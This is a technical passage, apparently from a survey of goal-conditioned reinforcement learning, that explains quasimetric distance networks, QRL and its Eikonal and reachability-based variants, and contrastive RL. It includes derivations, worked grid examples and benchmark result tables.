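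Small details can break the guarantee. According to Wang and Isola, the network as first described squared the symmetric part, and a squared distance can violate the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

*An Inductive Bias for Distances* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) introduced two earlier networks, Deep Norm and Wide Norm, which compute a generalised length for the difference between two latent vectors. Deep Norm uses a layered network whose weights between layers cannot be negative, so its output is convex and doubles when the input doubles. Together these properties imply the triangle inequality, since f(x + y) = 2f((x + y)/2) ≤ f(x) + f(y). Wide Norm combines many weighted Euclidean lengths and treats increases and decreases separately, which makes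 it asymmetric. It is much faster than Deep Norm when training compares every state in a batch with every other. For batches of 2,048, one Wide Norm took 2.4 milliseconds and a Deep Norm took 293.

Pitis and colleagues proved that both networks can approximate any asymmetric length. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the networks could not represent all quasimetrics, but Wang and Isola later proved that they can with a suitable encoder.

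Euclidean distance has no such guarantee, even for symmetric distances. For example, four places can form a ring, each one step from its two neighbours and two steps from the place opposite. Euclidean space cannot reproduce these distances in any number of dimensions. A point one step from both ends of a two-step line must be its midpoint. If two opposite places are the ends of that line, the other two must both be at its midpoint, at distance 0 from each other instead of 2.

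Wang and Isola compared the designs on a graph of 685,230 web pages joined by one-way links, where the distance from one page to another is the number of clicks it takes to get there. They trained on 2.5 million pairs of pages and tested on others. The errors below are averages over pairs where the second page can be reached from the first, and those for Deep Norm and the residual network come from versions that they corrected.

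| Network | Distance it computes | What it can represent | Mean error in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | any function of the pair | everything, including contradictions | 2.1 |
| Symmetric | plain distance between vectors | some symmetric distances only | 7.5 |
| Deep Norm | layered network on the difference | any quasimetric | 2.0 |
| Wide Norm | many weighted lengths of the difference | any quasimetric | 1.8 |
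| Metric Residual Network | symmetric part plus asymmetric part | any quasimetric | 2.5 |
| Interval Quasimetric Embedding | length covered by intervals | any quasimetric | 1.3 |

Penalising the unconstrained network for violating the inequality helped only marginally. The ranking of the quasimetric designs is less certain, because interval embeddings and residual networks each did best in tests run by their own inventors. Steccanella and colleagues use an even simpler formula, a mix of the largest and the average positive difference between the two vectors, and their methods were robust to the choice of quasimetric.

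### Long distances from short ones

The constraint lets a network infer distances absent from its training data. If it has learned that going from A to D takes 3 steps and from D to B takes 5, its estimate for A to B cannot exceed 8, even if no recorded trajectory goes from A to B. The two parts can come from different trajectories, so the architecture partly stitches trajectories together.

Steccanella and colleagues state this precisely for the minimum number of steps. The true distance is the largest function that obeys the triangle inequality, is zero from a state to itself, and is at most 1 for every pair of states connected by a single step. A route of k steps limits any such function to at most k, so none exceeds the true distance for any pair.

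However, these are only upper limits, so a network that outputs zero for every pair of states satisfies them all. Training therefore has to push states apart, which is the idea behind quasimetric reinforcement learning. The limits also spread errors, because underestimating a short distance lowers the limit on every longer route that includes it.

The constraint usually helps when data are scarce. Pitis and colleagues trained value functions on two 11 × 11 grid worlds with some states or goals left out, and Deep Norm and Wide Norm consistently did better than an unconstrained network on unseen pairs. The constrained networks also had lower errors on four of six larger graphs. The unconstrained network was more accurate on the other two, with a squared error of 5.8 against 10.6 on one of them.

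### What a symmetric distance does to the ledge

A symmetric network has to give the drop and the climb the same distance, although the true distances are 1 and 6. If it learns by regression, the best compromise is 3.5. If it instead treats each observed step as an upper limit on distance, the drop limits both directions to 1, which is the worse error.

Suppose the goal is the high cell and the agent is at the foot of the ledge. The largest symmetric distance within the limits puts the agent 1 step from the goal. It puts the five cells along the ramp at 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1, whereas their true distances are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An agent that tries to reduce this distance stays at the foot of the ledge, because climbing the ramp first increases the distance from 1 to 2 and then 3. Straight-line distance causes the same problem at the wall, but here the distance was trained on real steps.

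Wang and colleagues replaced the quasimetric in their method with a symmetric distance and tested it in MountainCar, where a car has to reach a hilltop and gravity makes some moves much easier than their reverse. The score over nine goals fell from 85.6 to 73.3, where 100 is what a planner with full knowledge of the environment achieves. For the original goal, the hilltop, the change made almost no difference (96.1 against 95.9), perhaps because the recorded episodes end there and no move leads away from it.

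Where moves are mostly reversible, a distance that allows for direction can perform worse than a symmetric one. Steccanella and colleagues replaced the symmetric distance in an earlier regression method with a quasimetric, then used each distance to guide a simple planner with a perfect simulator through three mazes. With long recorded trajectories, the quasimetric raised success in all three mazes, for example from 76% to 99% in the large one. With short trajectories that had to be stitched together, it lowered success in all three, from 45% to 17% in the large maze. Their own training objective, which also pushes random pairs of states apart, reached 100% on both kinds of data in that maze.

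### The mismatch with ordinary Q-learning

These networks can replace any critic, so an obvious way to use one is to put it into an existing algorithm. In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, the algorithm usually trains an actor (the policy network) alongside the critic. It repeatedly updates the critic to estimate the current actor's values and shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated values.

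Only the critic of an optimal actor has to be a quasimetric. During training, the critic must represent the values of actors that are not yet optimal, such as the one that needs 3, 5 and 20 steps for the three trips between A, D and B. A quasimetric network cannot represent these numbers. It has to lower the 20 or raise the 3 and the 5, so the actor learns from wrong estimates of its own performance.

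Wang and colleagues explain their results on simulated robot-arm tasks this way. They combined DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, with either an interval embedding or a metric residual network. These two versions were the slowest to learn the simplest task, moving the gripper to a point, and were generally among the worst on the others.

In MountainCar, the same kind of network helped a great deal. Ordinary Q-learning with relabelled goals scored 22.1 over the nine goals, while Q-learning with a quasimetric scored 85.5, matching Wang and colleagues' own method within the margin of error. The car has only a few actions, so the algorithm can compare them all and needs no separate actor. Wang and Isola likewise found that quasimetric networks generally improved Q-learning in a grid world with four actions and one-way doors.

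Liu and colleagues report the opposite result for continuous actions. Their residual network, inside DDPG with relabelled goals, matched or beat every alternative on 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. One likely reason is that their goal encoder receives the current state as well as the goal. The vector for B then depends on whether the agent is at A or at D, so the three distances no longer connect the same three points and the network need not obey the triangle inequality between states. Wang and colleagues call this kind of change a significant relaxation of the constraint. The test conditions also differed, since no method in Wang and colleagues' comparison had access to the true reward.

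Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that a quasimetric critic's performance depends heavily on how far ahead its training targets are taken. In a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, their method succeeded in 26.5% of attempts when the targets came from states at varying distances along the recorded trajectory, and in none when they came only from the next state. The mismatch may not be the cause, because one-step targets also carry information back slowly in ordinary networks.

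Their analysis also puts the mismatch to use. Suppose an algorithm first learns the distances of the policy that collected the data, and then replaces each one with the cheapest route through any intermediate state,

d(x, z) ← min over y of [d(x, y) + d(y, z)].

In the example, the distance from A to B falls from 20 steps to 3 + 5 = 8. Zheng and colleagues prove that a policy following the corrected distances does at least as well as the one that collected the data, if the number of states is finite and the data cover every action in every state.

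## Quasimetric reinforcement learning

Ordinary Q-learning has to represent the values of half-trained policies, which a quasimetric network cannot do. Wang and colleagues' quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) never estimates these values. It treats each recorded transition as an upper limit on the distance from its first state to its second, and pushes all pairs of states as far apart as these limits allow.

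### Pulling the chain tight

QRL trains a quasimetric network d to

- maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,
- while keeping d(s, s′) ≤ c for every recorded transition from s to s′.

Here c is the cost of the transition, which is 1 in most benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains with links of fixed length. The objects stop when the shortest chain is tight, so the distance between them is the length of that chain. If one route from A to B has 20 links and another has 8, the objects stop 8 links apart. In a quasimetric space, the chains can differ by direction. At the ledge, one link limits the distance for the drop, and a chain of six limits the distance for the climb.

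In a deterministic environment this yields exactly the optimal distance. As the previous section showed, the optimal distance is the largest quasimetric within the one-step limits for every pair at once. Any permitted function with the same average must therefore equal it on every pair that the sampling can produce.

The data must contain every transition on the shortest routes, but the eight steps from A to B can come from eight different trajectories.

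Linear programming can find optimal values with a similar maximisation, but it needs a constraint for every combination of state, action and goal. The MountainCar experiment below, with 25,600 states and three actions, would need about 2 billion constraints. The quasimetric network satisfies the triangle inequality automatically, so it needs only the constraints from about 200,000 recorded transitions.

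A second theorem assumes a network that can approximate any quasimetric, and lets distances exceed each limit by a small error of up to ε. The learned distance is then at most (1 + ε) times the true one. The share of pairs that fall short of that bound by more than δ steps is at most ε/δ times the average distance. With ε = 0.01 and an average distance of 100 steps, at most a tenth of the pairs fall short by more than 10 steps. The factor 1 + ε is harmless because it scales all distances equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

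### The loss in practice

Wang and colleagues turn the constrained problem into a single expression,

−E[φ(d(s, g))] + λ(E[max(0, d(s, s′) − c)²] − ε²).

The network is trained to minimise this objective, while λ, a non-negative Lagrange multiplier, is adjusted to increase it. If the average squared excess over the limits is larger than ε², λ rises and violations are penalised more heavily. If the excess is smaller, λ falls and the term that pushes states apart regains influence. All the experiments used ε = 0.25, which is too large for the second theorem to guarantee much. In the example above, the bound on the share of pairs would be 2.5, but a share can never exceed 1.

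The loss also limits only the average squared excess, whereas the theorem limits the excess on every transition. An average of 0.25² = 0.0625 could come from an excess of a quarter of a step everywhere, but also from almost 8 steps on one transition in a thousand and none elsewhere. The objective favours an uneven spread, because stretching the one step through a doorway lengthens every route between two rooms, while stretching a step in a corner lengthens few. Distances within a room could then be right while distances through the door are several steps too long.

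The function φ solves a different problem. Maximising d directly tends to inflate the weights in the network's last layers, and λ has to keep catching up, which slows training. Wang and colleagues therefore put less weight on distances that are already large, using

φ(x) = −100 log(1 + e^(5 − x/100)).

The paper describes φ as convex, but its slope falls from 0.99 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 500 and 0.007 at x = 1,000, so it is concave. The formula therefore gives less weight to large distances, as intended, whereas a convex function would give them more. Using φ does not change the exact solution, because the optimal distance is the largest permitted one for every pair at once. It also greatly reduces how strongly the objective pushes up distances between pairs with no recorded route between them, which would otherwise grow without limit.

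### Turning distances into action scores

An agent can use a distance between states to rank actions only if it knows where each action leads. Wang and colleagues therefore train a transition model T along with the distance. The model predicts the next latent state ẑ′ = T(z, a) from the current latent state z and an action a. The action's score is d(ẑ′, z_g) + c, where d(ẑ′, z_g) is the predicted remaining distance to the goal's latent state z_g and c is the cost of the step. The action with the lowest score is best.

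The training loss for T measures its error with the learned distance itself, in both directions:

½[d(ẑ′, z′)² + d(z′, ẑ′)²],

where z′ is the latent state that actually followed. This worked better than plain regression on the latent vectors, whose scale has no meaning. It also makes a local error bound hold for distant goals. If ẑ′ and z′ are within δ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality implies that their distances to any goal differ by at most δ. At A, the step towards the door leaves 7 steps to B and bumping into the wall leaves 8, so errors below half a step cannot change the choice.

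When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can score all of them. With continuous actions, a policy network learns to pick actions that minimise the predicted distance. For offline data, Wang and colleagues add a small penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

### MountainCar

For the MountainCar test, Wang and colleagues divided the car's position and speed into 160 bins each so they could compute the true distances. The data came from 1,019 episodes of random driving. They tested each method from all 25,600 states on the usual hilltop goal and nine other goals.

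| Method | Nine goals | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 | 95.9 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 73.3 | 96.1 |
| Contrastive RL | 53.8 | 83.9 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric network | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Shortest paths through recorded transitions only | 75.9 | 69.2 |
| Planning with full knowledge of the environment | 100 | 100 |

The symmetric distance did no worse than the quasimetric on the hilltop here, but when Wang and colleagues trained for the hilltop alone, the quasimetric did slightly better (97.7 against 95.4).

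Contrastive RL learns distances from which states followed which in the data, so they reflect the random driving that produced it. Its score over nine goals varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 33. Using a quasimetric network improved the score and made it more stable, but the distances still reflected random driving.

The fifth row is a check on generalisation. A planner given every recorded transition exactly, but nothing else, scored lower than QRL on both tests, so the network must have filled in transitions that the random driver never made.

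### Mazes and a robot arm

In maze2d, an agent learns from offline data to move through a two-dimensional maze. A score of 100 roughly matches a hand-written controller. On the benchmark's fixed goals, QRL averaged 142 over three mazes. MSG, an offline method that trains 64 critics, averaged 106, and contrastive RL averaged 62. QRL's lead over MSG came from the two larger mazes, where it scored 192 against 159 in the large maze and 164 against 57 in the medium one.

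In the smallest, U-shaped maze, QRL scored 72, below MSG at 101 and contrastive RL at 95. The standard deviation between runs was 26 for QRL and 46 for contrastive RL, so the gap between those two may be noise. With random goals in the same maze, QRL scored 151 and contrastive RL 142. Across all three mazes, QRL's lead over contrastive RL with random goals was only 6% to 10%. The fixed goal is harder for contrastive RL because the recorded agents were not trying to reach it.

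The learned distance also helped other methods. A planner that looked five steps ahead in QRL's own transition model averaged 51 on the fixed goals, compared with 16 for a planner of the same type that used the true simulator. The score of 16 comes from an earlier paper, so the settings may differ. Both planners scored far below QRL's trained policy.

Wang and colleagues also tested online learning with a simulated Fetch robot arm, which has 50 steps to move its gripper to a point, push a block to a target or slide an object to one. They measured how much experience QRL needed to exceed the success rate that contrastive RL reached after a million steps. QRL needed about 200,000 steps for pushing, making it 4.9 times as sample-efficient, and was 2.7 times as sample-efficient for sliding. QRL used two critics and exploration noise, which the original contrastive method lacks. Adding them to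 contrastive RL sometimes helped, but it still did not match QRL.

QRL learned to reach and push from camera images faster than the alternatives, but no method learned to slide. An image does not show the full state, so the next image can seem partly random to the agent. Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that QRL may tolerate some randomness, although its theory assumes none.

### The lucky jump

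However, random outcomes can mislead QRL badly. Suppose an agent at the foot of a low ledge can climb a ramp in 4 steps or try to jump straight up. A jump succeeds one time in ten and otherwise lands the agent back at the foot. Jumping until it works takes 10 steps on average, so the ramp is the better route.

In the data, each successful jump is a transition from the foot to the top, which limits the learned distance between them to at most 1. Each failed jump is a transition from the foot to itself. Wang and colleagues point out that such transitions never affect the loss, because a quasimetric always assigns them a distance of 0. This is harmless when outcomes are certain, but here the failures contain all the information about the risk. QRL therefore learns a distance of 1 where the best policy needs 4 steps. The error also spreads to other states, because any state k steps from the foot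 gets a distance to the top of at most k + 1.

The transition model does not correct the mistake. The drop from the top also takes one step, so the foot and the top are 1 apart in both directions. Because nine in ten jumps fail, the model minimises its squared error by predicting that a jump lands a tenth of the way from the foot to the top, which leaves a distance of 0.9. After one step up the ramp the distance is 2, because the learned distances imply that the agent could step back and jump, so the agent jumps. Standing still leaves a distance of 1, only slightly worse than jumping, so a small error in the model could make the agent wait at the foot forever.

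The loose limit in the practical loss can accidentally reduce the problem. If successful jumps make up fewer than about 7 in 1,000 recorded transitions, the permitted average excess lets the learned length of the jump grow to 4 steps. But the length of a reliable doorway that appears equally rarely in the data can grow in the same way, because the loss does not distinguish jumps that rarely succeed from reliable transitions that are rarely recorded.

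*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* identifies stochastic settings as a weakness of earlier quasimetric methods and addresses it by averaging over the possible next states. It averages e^(−d), the discounted chance of arrival, rather than the distance d. At γ = 0.9, repeated jumping then scores 0.47 and the ramp scores 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the agent takes the ramp.

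Results in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) provide some experimental evidence of the weakness. The paper uses OGBench, a collection of offline goal-reaching tasks that includes mazes with random teleporters. With data from long trips through a large ordinary maze, a point-like agent reached its goal in 90% of attempts when trained with QRL and 56% when trained with contrastive RL. In the teleporter maze, contrastive RL did better, both for the point (50% to 34%) and for a simulated ant (55% to 39%). With data from short trips, however, QRL did much better for the point in the teleporter maze (42% to 12%), probably because the agent also had to combine trajectories.

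### Limiting the slope instead of the step

QRL's limits apply only along recorded transitions, which cover a few of the directions in which an agent could move. Giammarino and Qureshi replace them with a condition on the slope of the distance. They derive it by letting the time step Δt shrink to zero:

1. Moving for a short time Δt costs Δt, so the triangle inequality gives d(s, g) ≤ Δt + d(s′, g).
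2. For a small Δt, d(s′, g) is about d(s, g) + Δt ∇d·v, where ∇d is the slope of the distance at s and v is the agent's velocity. It follows that ∇d·v ≥ −1, so no movement can reduce the distance by more than one unit per unit of time.
3. The best action reduces it at exactly this rate.
4. If the agent can move at speed 1 in every direction, the best action goes straight down the slope, and the condition becomes ‖∇d‖ = 1.

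The last condition is the Eikonal equation, which also gives the time at which a wave spreading at constant speed reaches each point. Eik-QRL pushes states and goals apart, as QRL does, and adds a penalty when the slope of the learned distance differs from 1. The penalty acts in all directions at once. Eik-QRL trains on random states and goals and needs no transitions. Training took less than 3% longer than with QRL.

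The equation can still produce detours around walls. No sampled states lie inside a wall, so the distance can rise steeply there, and pushing states apart makes it do so. The ledge is a harder case. An agent that can move equally fast in every direction can always retrace its path, so its true distance is symmetric. At the ledge, the distance to the high cell should rise from 0 to 6 over one cell, but the penalty discourages such a steep rise.

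The recovery theorem assumes deterministic and smooth dynamics, equal speed in all directions, and a region in which the agent can move in a straight line between any two points. A point-like agent in open space meets these assumptions, but walking robots do not, because their motion changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Giammarino and Qureshi also tried a version that keeps the recorded direction of motion from step 2, which avoids assuming equal speed, but it was hard to optimise. With data from long trips, this version got an ant through a medium maze in 31% of attempts, compared with 84% for Eik-QRL.

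For walking robots, Eik-HiQRL splits the problem between two critics. A quasimetric critic with the Eikonal penalty takes only the robot's position in the maze as input and helps choose subgoals. A second critic, trained with temporal differences, takes the full state as input and guides the robot to the next subgoal.

Their error analysis gives a reason to use a quasimetric for the long-range part. An agent on a line, 100 steps from its goal, compares the estimates for the two neighbouring cells, whose true values differ by only 2 steps. If each estimate has an independent error of about 10%, each is off by around 10 steps, and by their formulas the agent can go the wrong way up to 44% of the time. If the triangle inequality instead makes the long distance a sum of single steps, each with its own 10% error, the errors partly cancel, the total is off by about 1 step, and this upper bound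 falls to 8%. The analysis assumes that a quasimetric network behaves this way.

The experiments combine several changes, which need to be separated. The table shows success rates in percent after 100,000 training steps. "Long trips" are recordings of agents travelling to random goals, and "short trips" are pieces that the learner must stitch together.

| Agent, maze and data | QRL | QRL with subgoals | Eik-QRL with subgoals | Eik-HiQRL |
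|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, long trips | 69 | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Point, giant, short trips | 51 | 54 | 73 | 62 |
| Point, large, short trips | 84 | 91 | 78 | 75 |
| Ant, large, long trips | 54 | 85 | 74 | 86 |
| Ant, giant, short trips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47 |

The Eikonal penalty helped the point agent in the giant mazes, where its assumptions hold and the distances are long, but not in the large maze. For the ant agent, subgoals and the second critic mattered more. Subgoals also explain most of the improvement in avoiding walls. In the giant maze with long trips, the point agent touched a wall in 60% of steps with QRL, 20% with QRL and subgoals, and 18% with Eik-QRL.

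Giammarino and Qureshi also tested the full two-critic design with QRL's original limits in place of the Eikonal penalty. When trained on short trips, a simulated humanoid in a giant maze succeeded in 40% of attempts with the limits and 69% with the penalty. The two versions differed little in the medium and large mazes. The penalty also helped an ant in the teleporter mazes (60% against 45% with short trips), possibly because it does not make a lucky teleport count as a one-step route. But with data from noisy exploration, the ant succeeded in 7% of attempts with the penalty and 17% with the limits.

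Handling objects is still difficult. When a robot arm had to move a cube, Eik-HiQRL succeeded in 12% of attempts, about the same as QRL, while contrastive RL succeeded in 32%. Grasping abruptly changes what the arm can do, which does not fit a distance that varies smoothly. Eik-HiQRL did better in a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons, where it succeeded in 55% of attempts against 8% for QRL. Learning from random states alone is also at an early stage. A distance trained on 100,000 random gripper positions, without trajectories, guided the Fetch arm to its target in about 40% of attempts, although a straight line is usually enough for this task.

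### Movements that take several actions

Yamada and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that the condition on the slope should cover what an agent can do over a period of time, not just in an instant. Their example is a car. It cannot slide sideways, so the assumption of equal speed in all directions is wrong for it, but over several actions it can move sideways by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing.

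In their simplified car model, each of the four manoeuvres lasts a quarter of the total time τ, and the car ends up τ²/16 to the side. At τ = 2, the movement takes 2 units of time and shifts the car sideways by 0.25. The distance can therefore change by at most 2 over that shift, so its sideways slope can be at most 8. As τ shrinks to zero, the permitted slope grows without limit, so a condition based on a single instant does not constrain sideways movement.

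Their method, ReQRL, first estimates the set R of all displacements the agent can produce in τ. It then requires the largest predicted reduction over this set to equal the time spent:

max over δ in R of (−∇d·δ) = τ.

If the agent can move equally well in every direction, R is a ball of radius τ and this is the Eikonal equation again. A second condition requires that the distance near a wall not decrease towards the wall, so the direction of steepest descent never points through it.

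Both conditions come from the offline data. Yamada and colleagues fit a linear model of how the robot's position, velocity and orientation respond to actions, and add a margin for the model's errors. They run the model k steps forward, with k = 1 for the point, 12 for the ant, 16 for the car and 48 for the humanoid. The resulting set has a simple shape, so the maximum over it has an exact formula and training does not have to search over action sequences. For the walls, they map the positions in the data and treat the edge of the visited area as the boundary.

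The table compares success rates in percent, including GAS, which plans over a graph of recorded states. "Exploration" means data from noisy random movement.

| Robot, maze and data | QRL | Eik-HiQRL | ReQRL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant, long trips | 0 | 56 | 77 | 47 |
| Ant, large, exploration | 0 | 9 | 83 | 92 |
| Humanoid, large, short trips | 3 | 63 | 89 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant, short trips | 0 | 66 | 79 | 83 |
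| Car, giant, long trips | 1 | 13 | 60 | 40 |
| Car, giant, short trips | 0 | 5 | 45 | 31 |

Yamada and colleagues added a car to the benchmark's mazes, and it is the most direct test of their argument. ReQRL had the highest success rate in all six car tasks. It also hit walls less often than the other quasimetric methods when controlling the ant and the humanoid. In the giant maze with long trips, the ant touched a wall in 4% of steps with ReQRL, compared with 6% with Eik-HiQRL and 14% with QRL.

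It is less clear how much of this is due to the new conditions. ReQRL also gives the low-level policy plain coordinates as waypoints, whereas Eik-HiQRL uses a learned code. The weight of the main penalty differs between tasks by a factor of up to 1,000, so the method needs tuning. In the mazes, the critic's only input is the robot's position, so it gives a car facing the goal the same distance as a car facing away and leaves the turning to the low-level policy.

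Yamada and colleagues list further limits. A linear model may miss important parts of the dynamics, the estimates depend on how well the data cover the maze, and all their experiments are offline. Their bound on the distance error applies to the true set of reachable movements, not the estimated one.

They also assume deterministic dynamics, and their results do not include the teleporter mazes. The margin for model errors could even cause a milder form of the lucky-jump problem. The method takes the maximum over the set R, which includes this margin, so movement that the model does not predict counts as movement the agent could choose. On a slippery floor, for example, the method computes the distance as if the agent always slips toward the goal.

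## Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning depends on how often one state follows another, whereas QRL treats a jump that succeeds one time in ten like a step that always works. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from random states. They prove that the resulting score is a value function for reaching goals, up to a scaling factor.

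### Sampling the future

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, continues with its policy and stops at a random moment, with a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. The probability that it stops at g is

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ P(the agent is at g after k steps),

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This distribution over stopping places is the occupancy measure. The delay k follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from A to B in 8 steps and stays there has an occupancy of 0.9⁷ = 0.48 at B, the probability that the random stop comes at step 8 or later.

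The occupancy measure is also the value under a reward of 1 − γ for every step the agent spends at the goal. The expected discounted return is then the sum above, so Q(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a). In a continuous space, the probability of landing exactly on g is usually zero, so a probability density replaces the probability. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) point out in *C-Learning* that the usual reward of 1 for an exact match would make every value zero in a continuous environment with random outcomes.

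Training needs only recorded trajectories:

1. Draw a state s and the action a that the agent took there.
2. Draw a delay k from the geometric distribution and take the state k steps later in the same trajectory as the positive example g⁺.
3. Draw a future state from a random other state-action pair as the negative example g⁻.
4. Adjust the critic f to increase log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))).

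Here σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into the estimated probability that the goal is a true future state. The critic f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) is the inner product of two 64-dimensional vectors computed by separate networks. Negative pairs therefore take little extra compute, because every goal vector in a batch can be paired with every state-action vector. A batch of 256 gives 256 positive pairs and 65,280 negative ones.

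### Why the score is a value

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact derivation of the best possible critic. For one combination of s, a and g:

1. The combination appears among the positive examples with frequency p(s, a) · p(g | s, a), and among the negative ones with frequency p(s, a) · p(g), where p(g) is how common g is among all future states in the data.
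2. The factor p(s, a) multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the best score. What remains to maximise is p(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f)).
3. The slope of this expression is zero when σ(f) = p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)].
4. Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) = eᶠ, the best critic satisfies eᶠ = p(g | s, a)/p(g).

The best score is therefore

f\*(s, a, g) = log[p(g | s, a)/p(g)] = log Q(s, a, g) − log p(g).

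Suppose agents that step down from A have an occupancy of 0.30 at B, agents that step up have 0.12, and B makes up 0.15 of all future states in the data. The scores are log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for down and log(0.12/0.15) = −0.22 for up. If B were half as common in the data but the occupancies stayed the same, the scores would be 1.39 and 0.47. The gap is 0.92 in both cases because log p(g) is the same for every action, so the agent still steps down.

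Using the raw score to pick the nearest of several goals, however, favours places that agents rarely visit. Suppose a cell C has an occupancy of 0.03 after stepping down from A and a share of 0.01 in the data. Its score is log 3 = 1.10, higher than B's 0.69, although the agent is ten times less likely to be at C than at B. The raw score can also violate the triangle inequality. Later work fixes both problems by subtracting the raw score from the goal's score with itself.

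The agent trains a policy to choose actions that score highly for the given goal. Eysenbach and colleagues obtained the best results by training the policy on random goals. Training on goals from the same trajectory consistently gave poor results, perhaps because those goals are too easy to reach.

### A second loss and its hidden offset

InfoNCE, another contrastive loss, trains the network to pick the true future state for each state-action pair from a batch of candidates, instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Adding the same number to all the scores of one pair does not change the loss, so the best critic is the log ratio plus an arbitrary offset. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) explains that this offset may depend on the action, which makes the scores of different actions incomparable. If the offset were 0 for stepping down from A and 2 for stepping up, the scores would be 0.69 and 1.78,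 and the agent would wrongly step up.

One remedy, used by Eysenbach and colleagues, is a penalty that pushes the offset towards zero. *Arrive and Survive* subtracts the log of the average of eᶠ over random goals, which equals the offset when the critic is optimal. The loss can also be reversed so that the network picks the right state-action pair for each goal. The offset then depends only on the goal, so it does not affect the choice of action. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this reversed loss with a critic equal to minus the Euclidean distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g). That critic can never be positive, but the free offset for each goal makes up for this.

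### A distance for the policy that collected the data

The critic estimates where the recorded agents went, so it measures behavioural distance. If half of the trips from A to B took 8 steps, half took 20, and the agents stayed at B, the occupancy at γ = 0.9 is the average of 0.48 and 0.14, or 0.31. The occupancy would be about the same if every trip took 12 steps, although the best route takes 8.

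The data also mix trips towards different goals. Most agents that passed through A may have been heading elsewhere, which lowers the estimated chance of reaching B from A. The critic averages over all these goals, but the agent needs to know its chance of reaching B when it is trying to get there.

The critic does account for failures, however. In Hartikainen and colleagues' example with p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the goal occupancy is 0.009 for the risky 2-step route and 0.81 for the safe 3-step route if the agent stays at the goal. The critic therefore prefers the safe route, whereas regression on successful trips prefers the risky one.

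A policy trained on this critic picks the best next action, assuming the agent will afterwards behave as in the data. Eysenbach and colleagues show that training on a fixed dataset amounts to one approximate step of policy improvement, and collecting new data with the improved policy allows another. Their lemma assumes finitely many states and actions, an exactly optimal critic, and a filter that removes some training examples.

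The filter handles training examples recorded while the agent was pursuing a different goal. If an agent was heading for C and passed through B on the way, the recorded stretch from A to B becomes a training example for goal B. The filter keeps this example only if the ratio between the policy's probability of producing that stretch with goal B and with goal C is within ε of 1. By the lemma, the new policy's return for any goal then falls by at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

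This guarantee is weak at common discount factors. The return here is a probability, so the loss cannot exceed 1, but at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the bound permits a loss of 1.98. The bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.005, and a filter that strict would discard most examples unless the policy's actions barely depend on its goal. In an ablation, filtering could hurt performance. Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, so the lemma does not cover the algorithm that produced those results.

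### The 2022 results

The first experiments used no reward function and covered simulated robot arms, a maze and a four-legged "ant". When the input was the positions of the robot and the objects, most methods could move a gripper to a point, but only contrastive RL learned to pick up a block from one bin and place it in another. On the ant task, a method that directly modelled the distribution of future states did best, probably because the goal was just two coordinates. In a follow-up test that varied the number of goal coordinates, contrastive RL did better when there were four or more.

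With 64 × 64 pixel images, contrastive RL succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts at the two hardest arm tasks, while goal-conditioned imitation, the method that models future states and an actor-critic method with relabelled goals made no progress. In a separate comparison, contrastive RL outperformed the actor-critic method on every task when image augmentation, image reconstruction or an extra contrastive loss was added to that method, although augmentation did help it push a puck.

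Eysenbach and colleagues also tested the method on AntMaze, a set of offline tasks in which the ant has to cross a maze. They added a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, trained five critics and used the lowest score. The table compares the method's success rates, in percent, with those of goal-conditioned imitation and IQL, an offline method that uses temporal differences.

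| Maze and dataset | Imitation | IQL | Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 65.4 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 60.9 | 62.2 | 77.6 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 47.5 | 54.1 |

At the time, it was surprising that a method without temporal differences could perform best here. Its lead over IQL in the medium mazes is only about 1.5 points, which is within the variation between training runs. IQL did not relabel goals, so it learned from less information. Its figures also come from an earlier paper.

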